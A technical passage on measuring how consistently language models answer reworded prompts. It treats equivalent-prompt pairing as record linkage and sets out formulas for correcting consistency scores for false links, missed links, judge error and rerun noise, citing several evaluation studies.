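Another of the study's measures is more sensitive to false links. It is the share of questions on which a model's answers get at least two different labels across all the wordings, which was 15% for GPT-4.1 on GSM8K. One bad rewording is enough to put a question in this group, while it takes several to change the most common label. If each of eight rewordings had an independent 2% chance of being a false link, about 15% of questions would have at least one (1 − 0.98⁸). In practice, bad rewordings probably cluster on questions that are hard to reword, so they would affect fewer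 questions than that.

The stricter test covered only GSM8K. On SimpleQA, annotators disagreed with the original filter on about 3% of the pairs they checked, while GPT-4.1's mismatch rate was 13.9%. Even if all those disagreements were false links, they could hardly explain most of the mismatches, because a few bad rewordings seldom change the most common label.

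## How missed links hide inconsistency

A filter that removes false links also rejects some equivalent pairs. The score leaves out those pairs, so it misses any inconsistency in the model's answers to them.

According to *Analysis of Linked Files*, missed links in record linkage make estimates less precise by leaving researchers with fewer records. They also cause selection bias if some groups of people are harder to link than others.

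Missing some true pairs usually makes a consistency test only slightly less precise. An evaluator who finds 950 of about 1,300 true pairs has a margin of error about 17% wider than one who finds them all. If the missing pairs are a random sample, the violation rate is still right on average. Selection bias is more serious, because the pairs a filter misses may also be the ones a model answers inconsistently.

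### The rate over all true pairs

Let T be the violation rate over every true pair among the candidates. The evaluator linked a share r of these pairs, on which the model's rate is d_E, and missed the other 1 − r, on which its rate is d_M. Therefore

T = r·d_E + (1 − r)·d_M.

Even without false links, the test measures only d_E, which differs from T by

d_E − T = −(1 − r)(d_M − d_E).

The violation rate on correctly linked pairs equals the rate over all true pairs if the model is equally consistent on linked and missed pairs. Chen and Besenk's NLI filter, for example, has a recall of r = 0.73. If the violation rates were d_E = 0.05 on the true pairs it links and d_M = 0.15 on those it misses (both rates are invented), the rate over all true pairs would be T = 0.73 × 0.05 + 0.27 × 0.15 = 0.077, compared with 0.05 on the linked pairs. The missed 27% of pairs would contain 53% of the violations.

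Missed links can also make a score too high. According to *Causal Record Linkage*, the links that a program makes with high confidence tend to involve people with unusual details, so the linked sample contains too many atypical people. Something similar could happen with prompts. A matcher will probably pair a question about Cavendish bananas correctly because the pool contains few similar questions, but it may confuse questions about central banks. If a model is less consistent on obscure subjects, it will be more consistent on the missed pairs than on the linked ones. With d_M = 0.02, T would be 4.2%, so a score of 5% would be too high.

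### When two errors cancel

Adding the bias from false links gives the total error in the score:

D − T = (1 − p)(d_N − d_E) − (1 − r)(d_M − d_E).

*Causal Record Linkage* similarly splits the bias in an estimated treatment effect into two parts, one from false links within the linked sample and one from the difference between that sample and the original population.

With p = 0.95 and d_N = 0.60, as in the earlier example, false links add 2.75 percentage points and missed links subtract 2.70, so measured inconsistency is 7.75%, close to the correct 7.7%. But the 1,000 linked pairs contain about 78 apparent violations, 30 of them from false links, and the roughly 350 missed pairs contain another 53 real violations. Someone who reads only the 78 will miss more than half of the real ones.

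The errors may also stop cancelling when the model or the filter changes:

| Case | D | T | Share of reported violations from false links | Share of real violations missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model and filter | 7.75% | 7.70% | 39% | 53% |
| More consistent model (d_E = 0.01, d_M = 0.03) | 3.95% | 1.54% | 76% | 53% |
| Original model, stricter filter (p = 0.99, r = 0.50) | 4.56% | 7.70% | 13% | 74% |

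T is 80% lower for the more consistent model, but D is only 50% lower. In the last row, the stricter filter keeps easier pairs, so d_E falls to 0.04 and d_M is 0.114. With this filter, most reported violations are genuine, but the score is much too low.

Chen and Besenk defend their strict filter by arguing that avoiding false positives matters more than keeping every edit. This reasoning suits testers looking for faults to fix, because each false alarm wastes time, but it is less suited to evaluators measuring how often a model is inconsistent.

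### Distance in wording

A filter that requires similar words or similar embeddings keeps the rewordings closest to the original and drops the more distant ones. Of the prompts compared with prompt A earlier, only B was equivalent, and it had the lowest word overlap with A. If models are less consistent on distant rewordings, such a filter hides inconsistency. Recent evidence is mixed on whether they are.

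*SPENCE* (Safarzadeh, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested models that translate questions into SQL, a language for querying databases. GPT-5 wrote ten rewordings of each question, and a program ranked them by how many changes it takes to turn the original question's grammatical structure into the rewording's. One pair was "How many singers do we have?" and "How many singers are recorded in the database?"

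On SParC, a 2019 benchmark, the six models' accuracy stayed about the same or rose slightly on the one to three rewordings closest to the original question. It declined steadily on more distant rewordings, and on the most distant three it was in some cases more than 10 to 15 percentage points below accuracy on the original questions. An evaluator whose filter kept only the closest few rewordings would have concluded that wording hardly mattered.

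False links are unlikely to explain this trend. In a check of 100 examples from Spider, a similar benchmark, people judged over 85% of the rewordings equivalent, with no systematic difference between close and distant ones. Up to 15% may not have been equivalent, which could account for some of the lost accuracy at every distance. The study measured accuracy rather than consistency, but a ten-point fall in accuracy means the model went from right to wrong on at least 10% of the questions.

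The trend was much weaker on a newer benchmark. Safarzadeh and colleagues found an average Kendall's tau of −0.89 on Spider, from 2018, but −0.35 on BIRD, from 2023, where accuracy barely changed. Tau is −1 if accuracy falls at every step and around 0 if there is no trend. They suggest that the models had seen the older questions in training and partly remembered their wording, though they acknowledge that the benchmarks also differ in difficulty and style. If they are right, losing distant rewordings matters more for tests built from old public benchmarks than for tests built from new questions.

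Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, found that the amount of rewording had almost no effect on how often models changed their choices. They gave Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 50 medical dilemmas with two options each. They reworded the phrases that express values, such as a patient's wishes, aiming to change between 20% and 100% of the words. The correlation between the amount of rewording and how often the choice flipped was only 0.046. On average, fewer than 9% of choices flipped at every level of rewording, compared with 3% when the models saw the identical case again, and the difference was not statistically significant.

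This is good evidence that small changes in phrasing rarely alter these models' choices, but weaker evidence about distant rewordings. Chandak and colleagues changed one phrase at a time, so even a completely new phrase left much of the prompt the same. Their test also compared ranks instead of averages, so if most cases produced no flips, it could miss a few cases with many flips.

Model judges may also favour close wording. In *perturber* (2026), which describes a service for making altered versions of prompts, Llama-3.3-70B judged whether 313 pairs had the same meaning. Its acceptance of pairs had a correlation of −0.37 with the amount of surface change. That is a noticeable tendency to reject pairs that differ more, although the paper calls the two measures "nearly orthogonal". Some of those rejections may be correct, since a larger edit is more likely to change the meaning.

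### What strict tests of equivalence miss

Chen and Besenk's results show how a strict filter can change the mix of pairs in a test. Their language model made edits that either softened an important word or added a distraction.

| Edit | Accepted by both filters | Label preserved, according to people | Highest possible recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softened word | 80.6% | 89.8% | 90% |
| Added distraction | 37.3% | 78.1% | 48% |

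The last column assumes that every accepted edit preserved the label, so the real recall may be lower. The filters discarded at least half of the good distractions but perhaps only a tenth of the good softenings. On software issue reports, the distractions were also harder for DistilBERT. Before filtering, it changed its prediction on 16.01% of the distractions and 11.08% of the softenings. Some of those changes were probably correct responses to bad edits, so these rates don't measure d_M, but they fit the idea that filters discard difficult pairs.

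Tests that require a proof can have low recall even when they almost never accept a pair that isn't equivalent. *SemantEq* (2026) compares programs that check whether two formal mathematical statements are equivalent. For one of them, BEq+, it cites scores of 98.0 and 48.3, which appear to be its precision and recall in percent. If so, BEq+ misses more than half of the equivalent pairs. Failing to find a proof doesn't show that none exists, and a model may be least consistent on the pairs that need a long proof.

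However, missed pairs aren't always harder. When Faghih and colleagues added GPT-5.4-mini as a second judge on GSM8K, the average number of rewordings per question fell by almost half. Most of the discarded rewordings were probably good, because annotators had agreed with the original filter on most of the pairs they checked. Yet the mismatch rate changed by less than 1.5 percentage points for each of the fifteen models, falling for eleven and rising for four. If the discarded rewordings had been much harder than the rest, the rates should have fallen more clearly. But the comparison includes only rewordings that the first judge accepted, so it doesn't show how hard the ones it rejected were.

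### Requiring several filters to agree

Evaluators often accept a pair of prompts as equivalent only if it passes several filters. If the filters make their mistakes independently, their recalls multiply. Two filters with recalls of 0.73 and 0.90 have a combined recall of 0.73 × 0.90 ≈ 0.66, and five filters with a recall of 0.90 each would keep only 59% of the equivalent pairs.

The filters' mistakes are rarely independent. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine language models from seven families to label 1,000 inference items from the ChaosNLI dataset. All nine disagreed with the majority human label on 51 items, but independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item on average. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, so the nine models gave about as much information as two independent ones. Many of these items are contentious,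 and some of the "errors" may be reasonable readings.

If φ is the correlation between two filters' mistakes on true pairs, their joint recall is

r₁r₂ + φ√[r₁(1 − r₁)r₂(1 − r₂)].

With recalls of 0.73 and 0.90 and a φ of 0.39, the joint recall is 0.71, compared with 0.66 if the filters' misses were independent. Kohli's correlation covers all kinds of labelling error, so 0.71 is only an illustration. The joint recall could be as low as 0.63 if the filters never miss the same pair, or as high as 0.73 if the second filter misses only pairs that the first one also misses.

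Shared mistakes therefore reduce the loss of recall, but if the filters also tend to accept the same bad pairs, the second filter raises precision less than expected.

### When the judge and the tested model share a blind spot

Recall alone doesn't show how much inconsistency a judge hides. Suppose there are 1,000 equivalent pairs, and a model doesn't recognise the equivalence in 100 of them. It answers 60% of those inconsistently but only 2% of the other 900, which makes 78 violations, or 7.8%. Two judges each reject 100 of the equivalent pairs and accept no pairs that aren't equivalent, so both have a recall of 0.90. If one rejects its 100 pairs at random, the measured rate stays at about 7.8%. If the other misses the same equivalences as the model, it rejects exactly the 100 difficult pairs, and the measured rate falls to 2%.

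This is most likely if the judge is the tested model or a close relative. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models share more errors if they have the same developer or base architecture, and that more accurate models also share more errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) tested judges on datasets of preferences between responses and found that errors were about as correlated between judges from different providers as between judges from the same provider. Using a judge from another developer therefore seems a sensible precaution, but it may not help much.

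None of the studies discussed here directly tests whether a judge rejects the same equivalences that a tested model fails to recognise. The closest evidence comes from Liu and colleagues, who attribute the inconsistency in their logic puzzles to models not recognising equivalent rules. When they compared two rewritten versions of the puzzles, GPT-o3's answers went from right to wrong in 12.5% of cases and from wrong to right in 10.8%. If rewriting had simply made the puzzles harder, most changed answers should have gone from right to wrong. Telling the models the rules of equivalence made little difference. Accuracy on the rewritten puzzles rose from 67.7% to 70.4% for Gemini-2.5-flash-lite and fell from 66.9% to 66.1% for Qwen3-Next-80B.

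If that explanation is right, the same models might be poor judges of these pairs. But Liu and colleagues didn't ask them to judge equivalence. A judge sees both versions and only has to compare them, while the tested model sees one version and has to solve it, so a model could judge equivalence well even if it solves the problems badly.

Checking a judge model for favouritism in grading is less relevant to missed links, because a judge can grade fairly and still reject equivalences that other models in its family miss. In *Can Large Language Models Infer Causal Relationships from Real-World Text?* (2025), DeepSeek v3.2 scored answers about 0.12 higher than Gemini 3 Flash did, whether or not the answers came from a DeepSeek model. This suggests that DeepSeek v3.2 didn't favour its own family's answers.

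A shared blind spot could matter in the July 2026 study by Faghih and colleagues, because GPT-4.1-mini wrote the rewordings, judged them, and was also one of the thirteen models tested. It had the lowest mismatch rate on both mathematics benchmarks, at 2.66% and 4.11%, but it also had the highest accuracy on both, which may fully explain the low mismatch rates.

Faghih and colleagues say that their stricter filter, which added a second judge, rules out bias from any single model. It can reduce bias from false links, but it can't restore good rewordings that GPT-4.1-mini rejected. To find those, one could accept a rewording if either judge approves it, have people check the additions, and see whether GPT-4.1-mini's rate rises more than the other models' rates.

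### Relations recorded too weakly

An evaluator can link two prompts correctly and still miss violations by recording a weaker relation than the one that holds. Suppose A and B are equivalent, so a model should give them the same forecast. If the evaluator records only that A entails B, the test requires only that the forecast for A be no higher than the forecast for B. Forecasts of 70% for A and 50% for B then fail, but 50% for A and 70% for B pass, although they are just as inconsistent.

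If the model is equally likely to deviate in either direction, the weaker test misses half of the violations. If the evaluator applies that test to a share w of the equivalent pairs, the measured rate is d_E × (1 − w/2), where d_E is the true rate. For example, if w is 0.30, a true rate of 10% appears as 8.5%.

If one wording tends to raise the forecast, the share of violations missed depends on which direction of entailment the evaluator happened to record, and so does the score. For example, if B gets the higher forecast in 80% of the violations, a test based on "A entails B" finds 20% of them, while a test based on "B entails A" finds 80%.

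An NLI classifier can easily mislabel equivalent prompts A and B as a one-way entailment if it detects that A entails B but narrowly misses that B entails A. Keeping the pair with this label is still better than discarding it, which would hide every violation. But an audit of link precision won't reveal the error, because A really does entail B. Annotators have to check whether B also entails A.

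The same can happen with opposites. If the evaluator records only that A and D can't both be true, the test requires F(A) + F(D) ≤ 1. Forecasts of 30% and 40% pass, even though one of the two must be true if the meeting takes place.

A one-way constraint is also easier to satisfy than an equivalence, so failure rates are hard to compare across checks. In Paleka and colleagues' forecasting test, o1-mini failed paraphrase tuples about twice as often as consequence tuples. The one-way constraint probably explains part of the gap, but the two checks used different pairs of questions, so it's unclear how much.

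### Do strict paraphrases give a lower bound?

Faghih and colleagues describe their results as "conservative lower bounds" on how much models' answers vary with wording. They used a limited set of carefully filtered rewordings, while real users phrase questions in many more ways. They argue that if models are inconsistent on the filtered set, models should be at least as inconsistent in real use.

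The argument is plausible, but it needs the missed rewordings to be harder than the accepted ones, and hard enough to outweigh any false links. For D to be no higher than T when d_N is above d_E, link precision must satisfy

p ≥ 1 − (1 − r)(d_M − d_E) / (d_N − d_E).

For the score to be a lower bound on inconsistency, the precision p must be at least 95.1% in the running example and at least 99.1% for the more consistent model in the table. At a precision of 95%, the score in the running example therefore slightly overstates inconsistency. If the missed pairs are no harder than the found ones, the score stops being a lower bound as soon as there are any false links.

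The lower bound is therefore least reliable for the strongest models. Requiring GPT-5 to agree cut the mismatch rates of GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o on GSM8K by 28% to 49%, but the rate of Qwen-3 14B, which is about as accurate, fell by only 14%. False links may explain much of the larger drops. In that case, those three models' original scores are lower bounds only if the missed rewordings are hard enough to offset the mismatches that false links added. The human audit can't settle this. Faghih and colleagues describe it as a check of the rewordings they kept, so it doesn't show how many good ones the filter rejected or how models answer them.

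The claim also assumes that real users' wordings are at least as difficult as the tested ones. The pipeline discards rewordings that share 80% or more of their words with the original, which are probably easier. If half of real rewordings were near copies with a violation rate of 1%, and the other half had the tested rate of 5%, the rate in real use would be 3%.

The argument works better for another of the study's measures, the share of questions whose answers get at least two different labels. Adding wordings can't remove a label that a question already has, so this share can only stay the same or rise. If there are no false links or grading errors, the measured share is a lower bound on what a larger set of wordings for the same questions would show. The mismatch rate isn't guaranteed to be a lower bound, because extra wordings can change the most common label to match the label for the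 original question.

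## Correcting a consistency score for linkage error

An evaluator who can estimate the linkage errors doesn't have to settle for a bound on inconsistency. Measured inconsistency, D, mixes the violation rate on true pairs, d_E, with the rate on false links, d_N, and link precision, p, sets the proportions. Solving for the rate on true pairs gives

d_E = (D − (1 − p)·d_N) / p.

In the running example, D is 7.75%, p is 0.95 and d_N is 0.60. False links contribute 0.05 × 0.60, or 3 percentage points. Subtracting them leaves 4.75 points, and dividing by 0.95 gives the true rate of 5%.

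The result depends heavily on the inputs. The table keeps D at 7.75% and shows d_E for other values of p and d_N:

| | d_N = 0.40 | d_N = 0.60 | d_N = 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0.98 | 7.1% | 6.7% | 6.3% |
| p = 0.95 | 6.1% | 5.0% | 3.9% |
| p = 0.92 | 4.9% | 3.2% | 1.5% |

With d_N at 0.60, lowering p from 0.98 to 0.92 cuts the corrected rate from 6.7% to 3.2%. The corrected rate is this sensitive to p because a false link is twelve times as likely as a true pair to produce a violation. Among 1,000 linked pairs, three points of precision are 30 pairs, which produce about 18 violations if they are false links but only one or two if they are true pairs. The set has just 47.5 genuine violations, so an error of three points in p changes the corrected rate by about a third.

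An audit of 200 accepted pairs leaves roughly this much uncertainty about p. Annotators would have to check about 1,800 pairs to estimate p to within one percentage point. If the estimate of p falls below about 0.87, the corrected rate becomes negative, which means the inputs are incompatible. Reporting the rate as zero would hide this incompatibility.

### Estimating the inputs

A random audit of accepted pairs estimates p, but it finds few of the false links that cause violations. Annotators can look for those directly by reading every pair on which the model broke the constraint. If they confirm that a share g of these pairs are equivalent, then

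d_E = g·D / p.

Suppose 2,000 linked pairs produce 155 violations, and annotators find that 95 of them are on true pairs. The corrected rate is 5.2% if p is 0.92 and 4.8% if p is 0.98. This calculation doesn't use d_N, and p affects only the number of true pairs in the denominator, so the uncertainty about p that moved the first estimate by 3.5 points moves this one by about 0.3.

This method is more sensitive to labeling errors. Ten wrong labels among the 155 could change the result by half a point. The evaluator should mix the violated pairs with others so that annotators can't tell which ones the model failed. Each new model produces new violations to label, but existing labels can be reused because equivalence depends only on the prompts and the stated assumptions.

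If there are too many violations to read, the evaluator needs an estimate of d_N. The best source is the false links that annotators find among accepted pairs, but an audit of 200 pairs at a precision of 0.95 yields only about ten false links. If the model breaks the constraint on six of the ten, d_N could be anywhere from about 0.26 to 0.88, and d_E would fall from 6.8% to 3.5% across that range.

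The evaluator can write more near misses, such as A and C, and ask the model those too. To count, they should first pass the same filter as the real pairs, since those that fail don't resemble the false links in the test. Their mix should also match that of the false links found in the audit. If two-thirds of those links are entailments recorded as equivalence, two-thirds of the near misses should be entailments too.

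Correcting for missed links requires an audit of rejected pairs. The audit is used to estimate link recall, r, and the model's answers to the true pairs it finds are used to estimate d_M, the violation rate on missed pairs. The earlier audit of 100 rejected pairs found six true ones, which left a range of 0.59 to 0.87 for recall. Even if the evaluator knew that d_E was 5% and d_M was 15%, the rate over all true pairs could be anywhere from 9.1% at the lowest recall to 6.3% at the highest. Six pairs are also far too few to estimate d_M. Without a much larger audit of rejected pairs, the corrected score applies only to the kind of pair that the filter can recognise.

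Making the filter stricter is no substitute for these estimates, because it trades false links for missed ones.

### The Rogan-Gladen correction

Epidemiologists have a similar problem when they estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Let q₁ be the test's sensitivity, the share of sick people it flags, and q₀ its specificity, the share of healthy people it clears. If a share θ of the population is sick, the test flags a share

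f = θ·q₁ + (1 − θ)(1 − q₀).

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the solution in 1978:

θ = (f + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1).

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to language models that grade answers, and estimates sensitivity and specificity from a human-labelled sample.

Both corrections start from an overall rate measured across two mixed groups. Rogan and Gladen use the rate in each group to find the groups' sizes, while the consistency correction uses the sizes to find one of the rates.

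Their formula can also give p for a new pool of prompts. In the earlier example of 1,000 candidates, the matcher linked 18% of the pairs, with a sensitivity (recall) of 0.75 and a specificity of 770/800, or 0.9625. The formula gives θ = 0.1425/0.7125 = 0.20, which matches the 200 true pairs. Suppose the same matcher links only 9% of the pairs in another pool. Then θ is 7.4%, and precision is 0.75 × 0.074/0.09, or about 0.61, compared with 0.83 in the first pool. The calculation assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay the same, which they won't if the new pool has more near misses.

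Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, used the correction to estimate how often two reviewers of a scientific paper raise the same issue. Their judge correctly classified 61 of 70 similar pairs of texts and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. At that specificity, it would call about 3% of pairs similar even if none were, so the correction matters most when true matches are rare.

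The correction also needs enough labels. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) studied whether models recommend products that exist in a shop's catalogue. For one catalogue, it estimated the judge's specificity from only three labels, and three of the four corrected rates came out below zero.

The denominator, q₀ + q₁ − 1, is called Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses, so dividing by it magnifies the other errors when the judge is poor. The consistency correction divides by p, which is usually close to 1, so it magnifies them very little. But it can still add more error than it removes. For example, when d_E is 5%, d_N is 60% and precision is 99%, false links raise D by only 0.55 percentage points. Estimating p and d_N from an audit of 200 pairs adds a standard error of about the same size.

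### Error rates that differ by model or topic

The most serious failures happen when an evaluator applies one set of error rates to models or topics that need different ones. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had judges grade the answers of two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, to biology questions. Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen, but the raw grades from one judge, Mistral Large, put it 12.7 points behind. A Rogan-Gladen correction that used the same error rates for both models put Gemma 33 points behind, with a 95% interval from 19 to 49. The shared correction made the error worse because the judge's J was 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's.

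On mathematics questions, the interval for the difference in the judge's J between the two models included zero. The models were almost equally accurate, but the shared correction still put Gemma 8.9 points behind. When two models are nearly tied, error rates that look similar are therefore not enough to justify a shared correction.

In a consistency test, every model answers the same pairs, so p is the same for all of them, but d_N differs between models. Models X and Y from the earlier example have true rates of 4% and 5%, and false links reverse their order, giving measured rates of 7.30% and 6.75%. If the evaluator uses their average d_N of 0.55 for both, the corrected rates are 4.8% and 4.2%, still in the wrong order. A shared d_N can never change the order, because the correction subtracts the same amount from every score and divides by the same p. Using each model's own d_N, 0.70 for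 X and 0.40 for Y, recovers the true rates of 4% and 5%.

Link precision varies by topic. In the earlier benchmark of medical and election questions, the model had a true rate of 5% on both topics, but link precision was 0.99 for medicine and 0.85 for elections. If the topics have equally many pairs, overall precision is 0.92. Using 0.92 to correct both scores gives 0.8% for medicine and 9.2% for elections. These average to the true 5%, but each is off by 4.2 percentage points. *Analysis of Linked Files* describes the same weakness in methods that assume every record has the same chance of a correct link. It also describes a partial remedy, which is to assume equal chances only within subgroups.

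### Estimating false links without labels

Human labels are expensive, so statisticians have looked for ways to measure linkage errors without them. *Models of linkage error for capture-recapture estimation without clerical reviews* (Dasylva, Goussanou and Nambeu, 2024) builds on a method that counts the links each record gets. Suppose a program links survey records to a complete census, so each record has exactly one true match. A record with no link must then be a missed match, and a record with three links must have at least two false ones.

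If all records are equally easy to match, the average number of links per record and the share of records with no link are enough to estimate recall and precision. Let s be the chance that the program finds a record's true match, and λ the average number of false links per record. The average number of links is then s + λ, and the share of records with no link is about (1 − s)e^(−λ). If these are 1.0 and 9.05%, then s is 0.90 and λ is 0.10, so recall and precision are both 0.90. Real records aren't equally easy to match, so the full model divides them into classes. Dasylva and colleagues extend it to incomplete lists.

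The method transfers poorly to found prompts, because a popular question may have twenty equivalents in the pool while an unusual one may have none. It would work for a pool where every prompt has exactly one partner, but an evaluator who built such a pool would already know the pairs.

Robach, Hof and van de Wiel (2025), in *False Discovery Estimation in Record Linkage*, use decoys instead. To link file A to a larger file B, they add made-up records to B and count how many of them the program links to real records in A. Every such link must be false. The estimated share of false links, which is 1 − p, is

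(linked decoys × size of B / number of decoys) / number of real links.

If the researcher adds 1,000 decoys to the 10,000 records in B, and the program links 20 decoys and 4,000 real records, the estimated share of false links is 20 × 10/4,000, or 5%. The decoys must never be true matches, must follow the same distribution as the records in B, and must barely change how the real records are linked. Robach and colleagues recommend adding decoys equal to about 10% of the larger file and averaging the estimate over several runs.

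The method was tested on surveys where the true links were known. On an Italian household survey, 70% of the links made by the program fastLink were false. The decoy estimate was about 64%, while fastLink's own match probabilities implied only 13%. Across all tests, the decoy estimates were off by about 15% of the true value on average. In the worst case with a low error rate, 7% of the links were false and the estimate was about 17%. An error of that size in 1 − p would make a corrected consistency score unreliable, so decoys are better for detecting a bad set of links than for making fine corrections to the score.

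None of the studies discussed here has tried decoys on prompts, so this is a proposal. An evaluator could add made-up prompts to the pool, with changed thresholds, deadlines or data sources, and count how many the matcher links to real ones. Someone would have to check that no decoy has an equivalent in the pool, because a made-up prompt with the same content as a real one is equivalent to it. Records about people don't have this problem, since a made-up person is still a different person from a real one with the same sex, birth year and region.

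The decoys would also need a realistic number of near misses. If the evaluator made each one by editing a real prompt, every decoy would closely resemble at least one prompt in the pool, and the estimate of false links would probably be too high. Decoys on unrelated subjects would make it too low. Each decoy that the matcher linked would give the evaluator a known false link, and the tested model's answers to these pairs would help estimate d_N.

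### Using match probabilities

Some matchers give each pair a probability of being a true match. Weighting pairs by this probability reduces the bias from false links but can leave most of it. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 linked pairs have a match probability of 0.99 and the other 100 have 0.59, so p is again 0.95. With d_E at 5% and d_N at 60%, the violation rates in the two groups are 5.55% and 27.55%. The plain average is 7.75%, and the weighted average is 6.9%. The weighted average is still too high because false links in the second group get a weight of 0.59.

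The evaluator can do better by modelling the mixture. Among pairs with match probability π, the expected violation rate is

π·d_E + (1 − π)·d_N,

which is a straight line in π. The line through the two groups reaches 5% at π = 1 and 60% at π = 0, so it recovers both d_E and d_N without any extra labels. The weighting methods in *Analysis of Linked Files* rest on a similar idea, since they model each linked outcome as a weighted mixture over the records it might belong to.

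This method requires accurate probabilities. If the matcher reports 0.80 for the doubtful pairs when the true figure is 0.59, the line gives 4.4% for d_E and an impossible 120% for d_N. The method also assumes that true pairs have the same violation rate in the doubtful group as elsewhere. If the model breaks the constraint on 15% of the true pairs in that group, perhaps because their wording is unusual, the real d_E is 5.6%, but the line gives 4.9% because some genuine inconsistency is attributed to false links.

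Multiple imputation instead repeats the analysis over several plausible sets of links:

1. Draw M sets of links at random, using the match probabilities. The draws should respect transitivity.
2. Calculate the score and its sampling variance in each set.
3. Average the M scores to get the final estimate.
4. Add the average sampling variance, Ū, to the variance between the scores, B, to get the total variance Ū + (1 + 1/M)·B.

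Its main use is to show how far uncertainty about the links affects the score. In the example with two groups, the scores would vary between sets with a standard deviation of about 0.3 points, which raises the standard error from about 0.82 to 0.88 points and slightly widens the interval. But the average would still be wrong, at about 6.9%, because each set includes doubtful pairs at the same rate as the weights did.

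The bias remains because the draws ignore the model's answers. *Analysis of Linked Files* advises including the relationships under study when drawing the links, and Briscolini and colleagues do this with a joint model that gives less weight to pairs that don't fit the statistical analysis. That makes sense for linking incomes to tax records, but in a consistency test it would treat disagreement between a model's answers as evidence that the prompts aren't equivalent. A single violation would lower a pair's match probability from 0.59 to 0.11. Many of those pairs really would be false links, but the method could also discount true matches with unusual wordings on which the model is inconsistent. Each tested model would also have its own set of equivalent prompts.

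### Combining machine labels with a human sample

Prediction-powered inference needs no match probabilities. A machine labels every item, people label a random sample, and the difference between the two on that sample corrects the machine's average. If Y is the human label, Ŷ the machine's label, and m the number of items in the sample, the estimate is

(average of Ŷ over the large set) − (1/m) Σ(Ŷ − Y).

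Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) show in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that this estimator is unbiased however poor the machine labels are, as long as people label a random sample. They also prove that it is more precise than the Rogan-Gladen correction in large samples.

For a consistency test, Y can be 1 if the answers break the constraint and a person judges the prompts equivalent. Ŷ is defined the same way, except that a model judges equivalence. Suppose there are 10,000 linked pairs, and the model's judgments give a violation rate of 6.0%. In a random sample of 500 pairs, the model's judgments give 31 violations and people's give 24, a difference of 1.4 percentage points. Subtracting this difference from 6.0% gives a corrected share of 4.6% of all linked pairs, and dividing by a precision of 0.95 gives a d_E of 4.8%.

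If the judge and the people disagree on only 11 of the 500 pairs, the 95% interval for the corrected share is about ±1.4 points. The human sample alone would give ±1.9 points, and people would have to label almost twice as many pairs to narrow that to ±1.4.

Without a second judge, the evaluator can set Ŷ to 1 whenever the answers break the constraint. The estimate is then D minus the share of audited pairs that are false links and whose answers break the constraint. This is the numerator of the formula for d_E, with (1 − p)·d_N measured directly as a single share.

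A refined version, PPI++, multiplies the judge's contribution by a number λ, chosen to minimise the variance. As the judge gets worse, λ approaches zero and the estimate depends increasingly on the human labels alone. In the biology comparison, PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 13 to 15 points instead of 4.8. Fiedler concludes that every estimate deserves serious doubt when the judge is that poor.

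Prediction-powered inference usually needs new human labels for every model, because people must grade that model's answers. Here, people label only whether two prompts are equivalent, and a program can combine those labels with any model's answers. The evaluator can therefore correct each model's score separately without more labelling, provided that the comparison of answers is reliable. But genuine violations are rare. If a model's true violation rate is 1%, a random sample of 500 pairs will contain about five, so the evaluator should sample violations more heavily and weight the results to compensate.

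### Separating rerun noise

Even perfect links leave rerun noise in the score. Suppose a model's average answers to two wordings are μ_X and μ_Y, and the evaluator wants the squared difference (μ_X − μ_Y)². With n answers to each wording, the sample averages X̄ and Ȳ are each off by a random amount, with variances Var(X)/n and Var(Y)/n. If the answers are independent, then on average

E[(X̄ − Ȳ)²] = (μ_X − μ_Y)² + Var(X)/n + Var(Y)/n.

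The squared difference of the sample averages is therefore too large, and subtracting the last two terms removes the bias. The evaluator can estimate both variances from the repeated answers if each wording has at least two.

Suppose a model answers 0.2 or 0.8 at random to both wordings. Its answers to each wording have a variance of 0.09, so with 20 answers per wording, noise alone produces an average squared difference of 0.009. If the two sample averages are 0.53 and 0.44, the corrected estimate is 0.0081 − 0.009 = −0.0009. Negative estimates should stay in the average over all pairs, because replacing them with zero would bring back the upward bias.

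Oesterheld used this estimator in a small experiment on whether models that are better at judging conceptual arguments are also more consistent. Models scored critiques of such arguments and reworded versions of those critiques. Oesterheld approved all 398 rewordings by hand and collected 20 to 40 answers per wording. A model could look consistent by giving everything nearly the same score, so Oesterheld divided the result by the variance of the model's scores across the whole dataset. However, a model that often gives extreme scores has a larger variance, so this correction makes it look more consistent.

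Across 32 models, inconsistency had a correlation of 0.38 with error on the scoring task. Including one extremely inconsistent outlier reduced the correlation to 0.19, which was not statistically significant. Among 116 random combinations of prompt and sampling settings for GPT-5 Nano, the correlation was 0.24, and in a similar test of Claude Haiku 3 it was close to zero. Better judges therefore seem somewhat more consistent, but the relationship is weak. False links could partly explain this, if some rewordings changed how good a critique was.

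In October 2026, Faghih and colleagues directly compared the effects of rewording a question and rerunning it. Four models answered about 400 benchmark questions in seven wordings each, five times per wording. In 11 of 12 combinations of model and benchmark, two answers to different wordings differed in correctness more often than two answers to the same wording. For Qwen-3 8B on TruthfulQA, the rates were 17.2% and 6.6%. In the remaining combination, the model got only about 1% of the questions right, which left little room for variation.

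The gap between these rates measures the same thing as Oesterheld's estimator. If a model is right with probability a on one wording and b on another, answers to different wordings disagree with probability a(1 − b) + b(1 − a). Repeated answers to the same wording disagree with probability a(1 − a) + b(1 − b), averaged over the two wordings. The difference is (a − b)². For Qwen, the gap of 10.6 points corresponds to a typical difference between wordings of about 33 percentage points in the chance of a correct answer.

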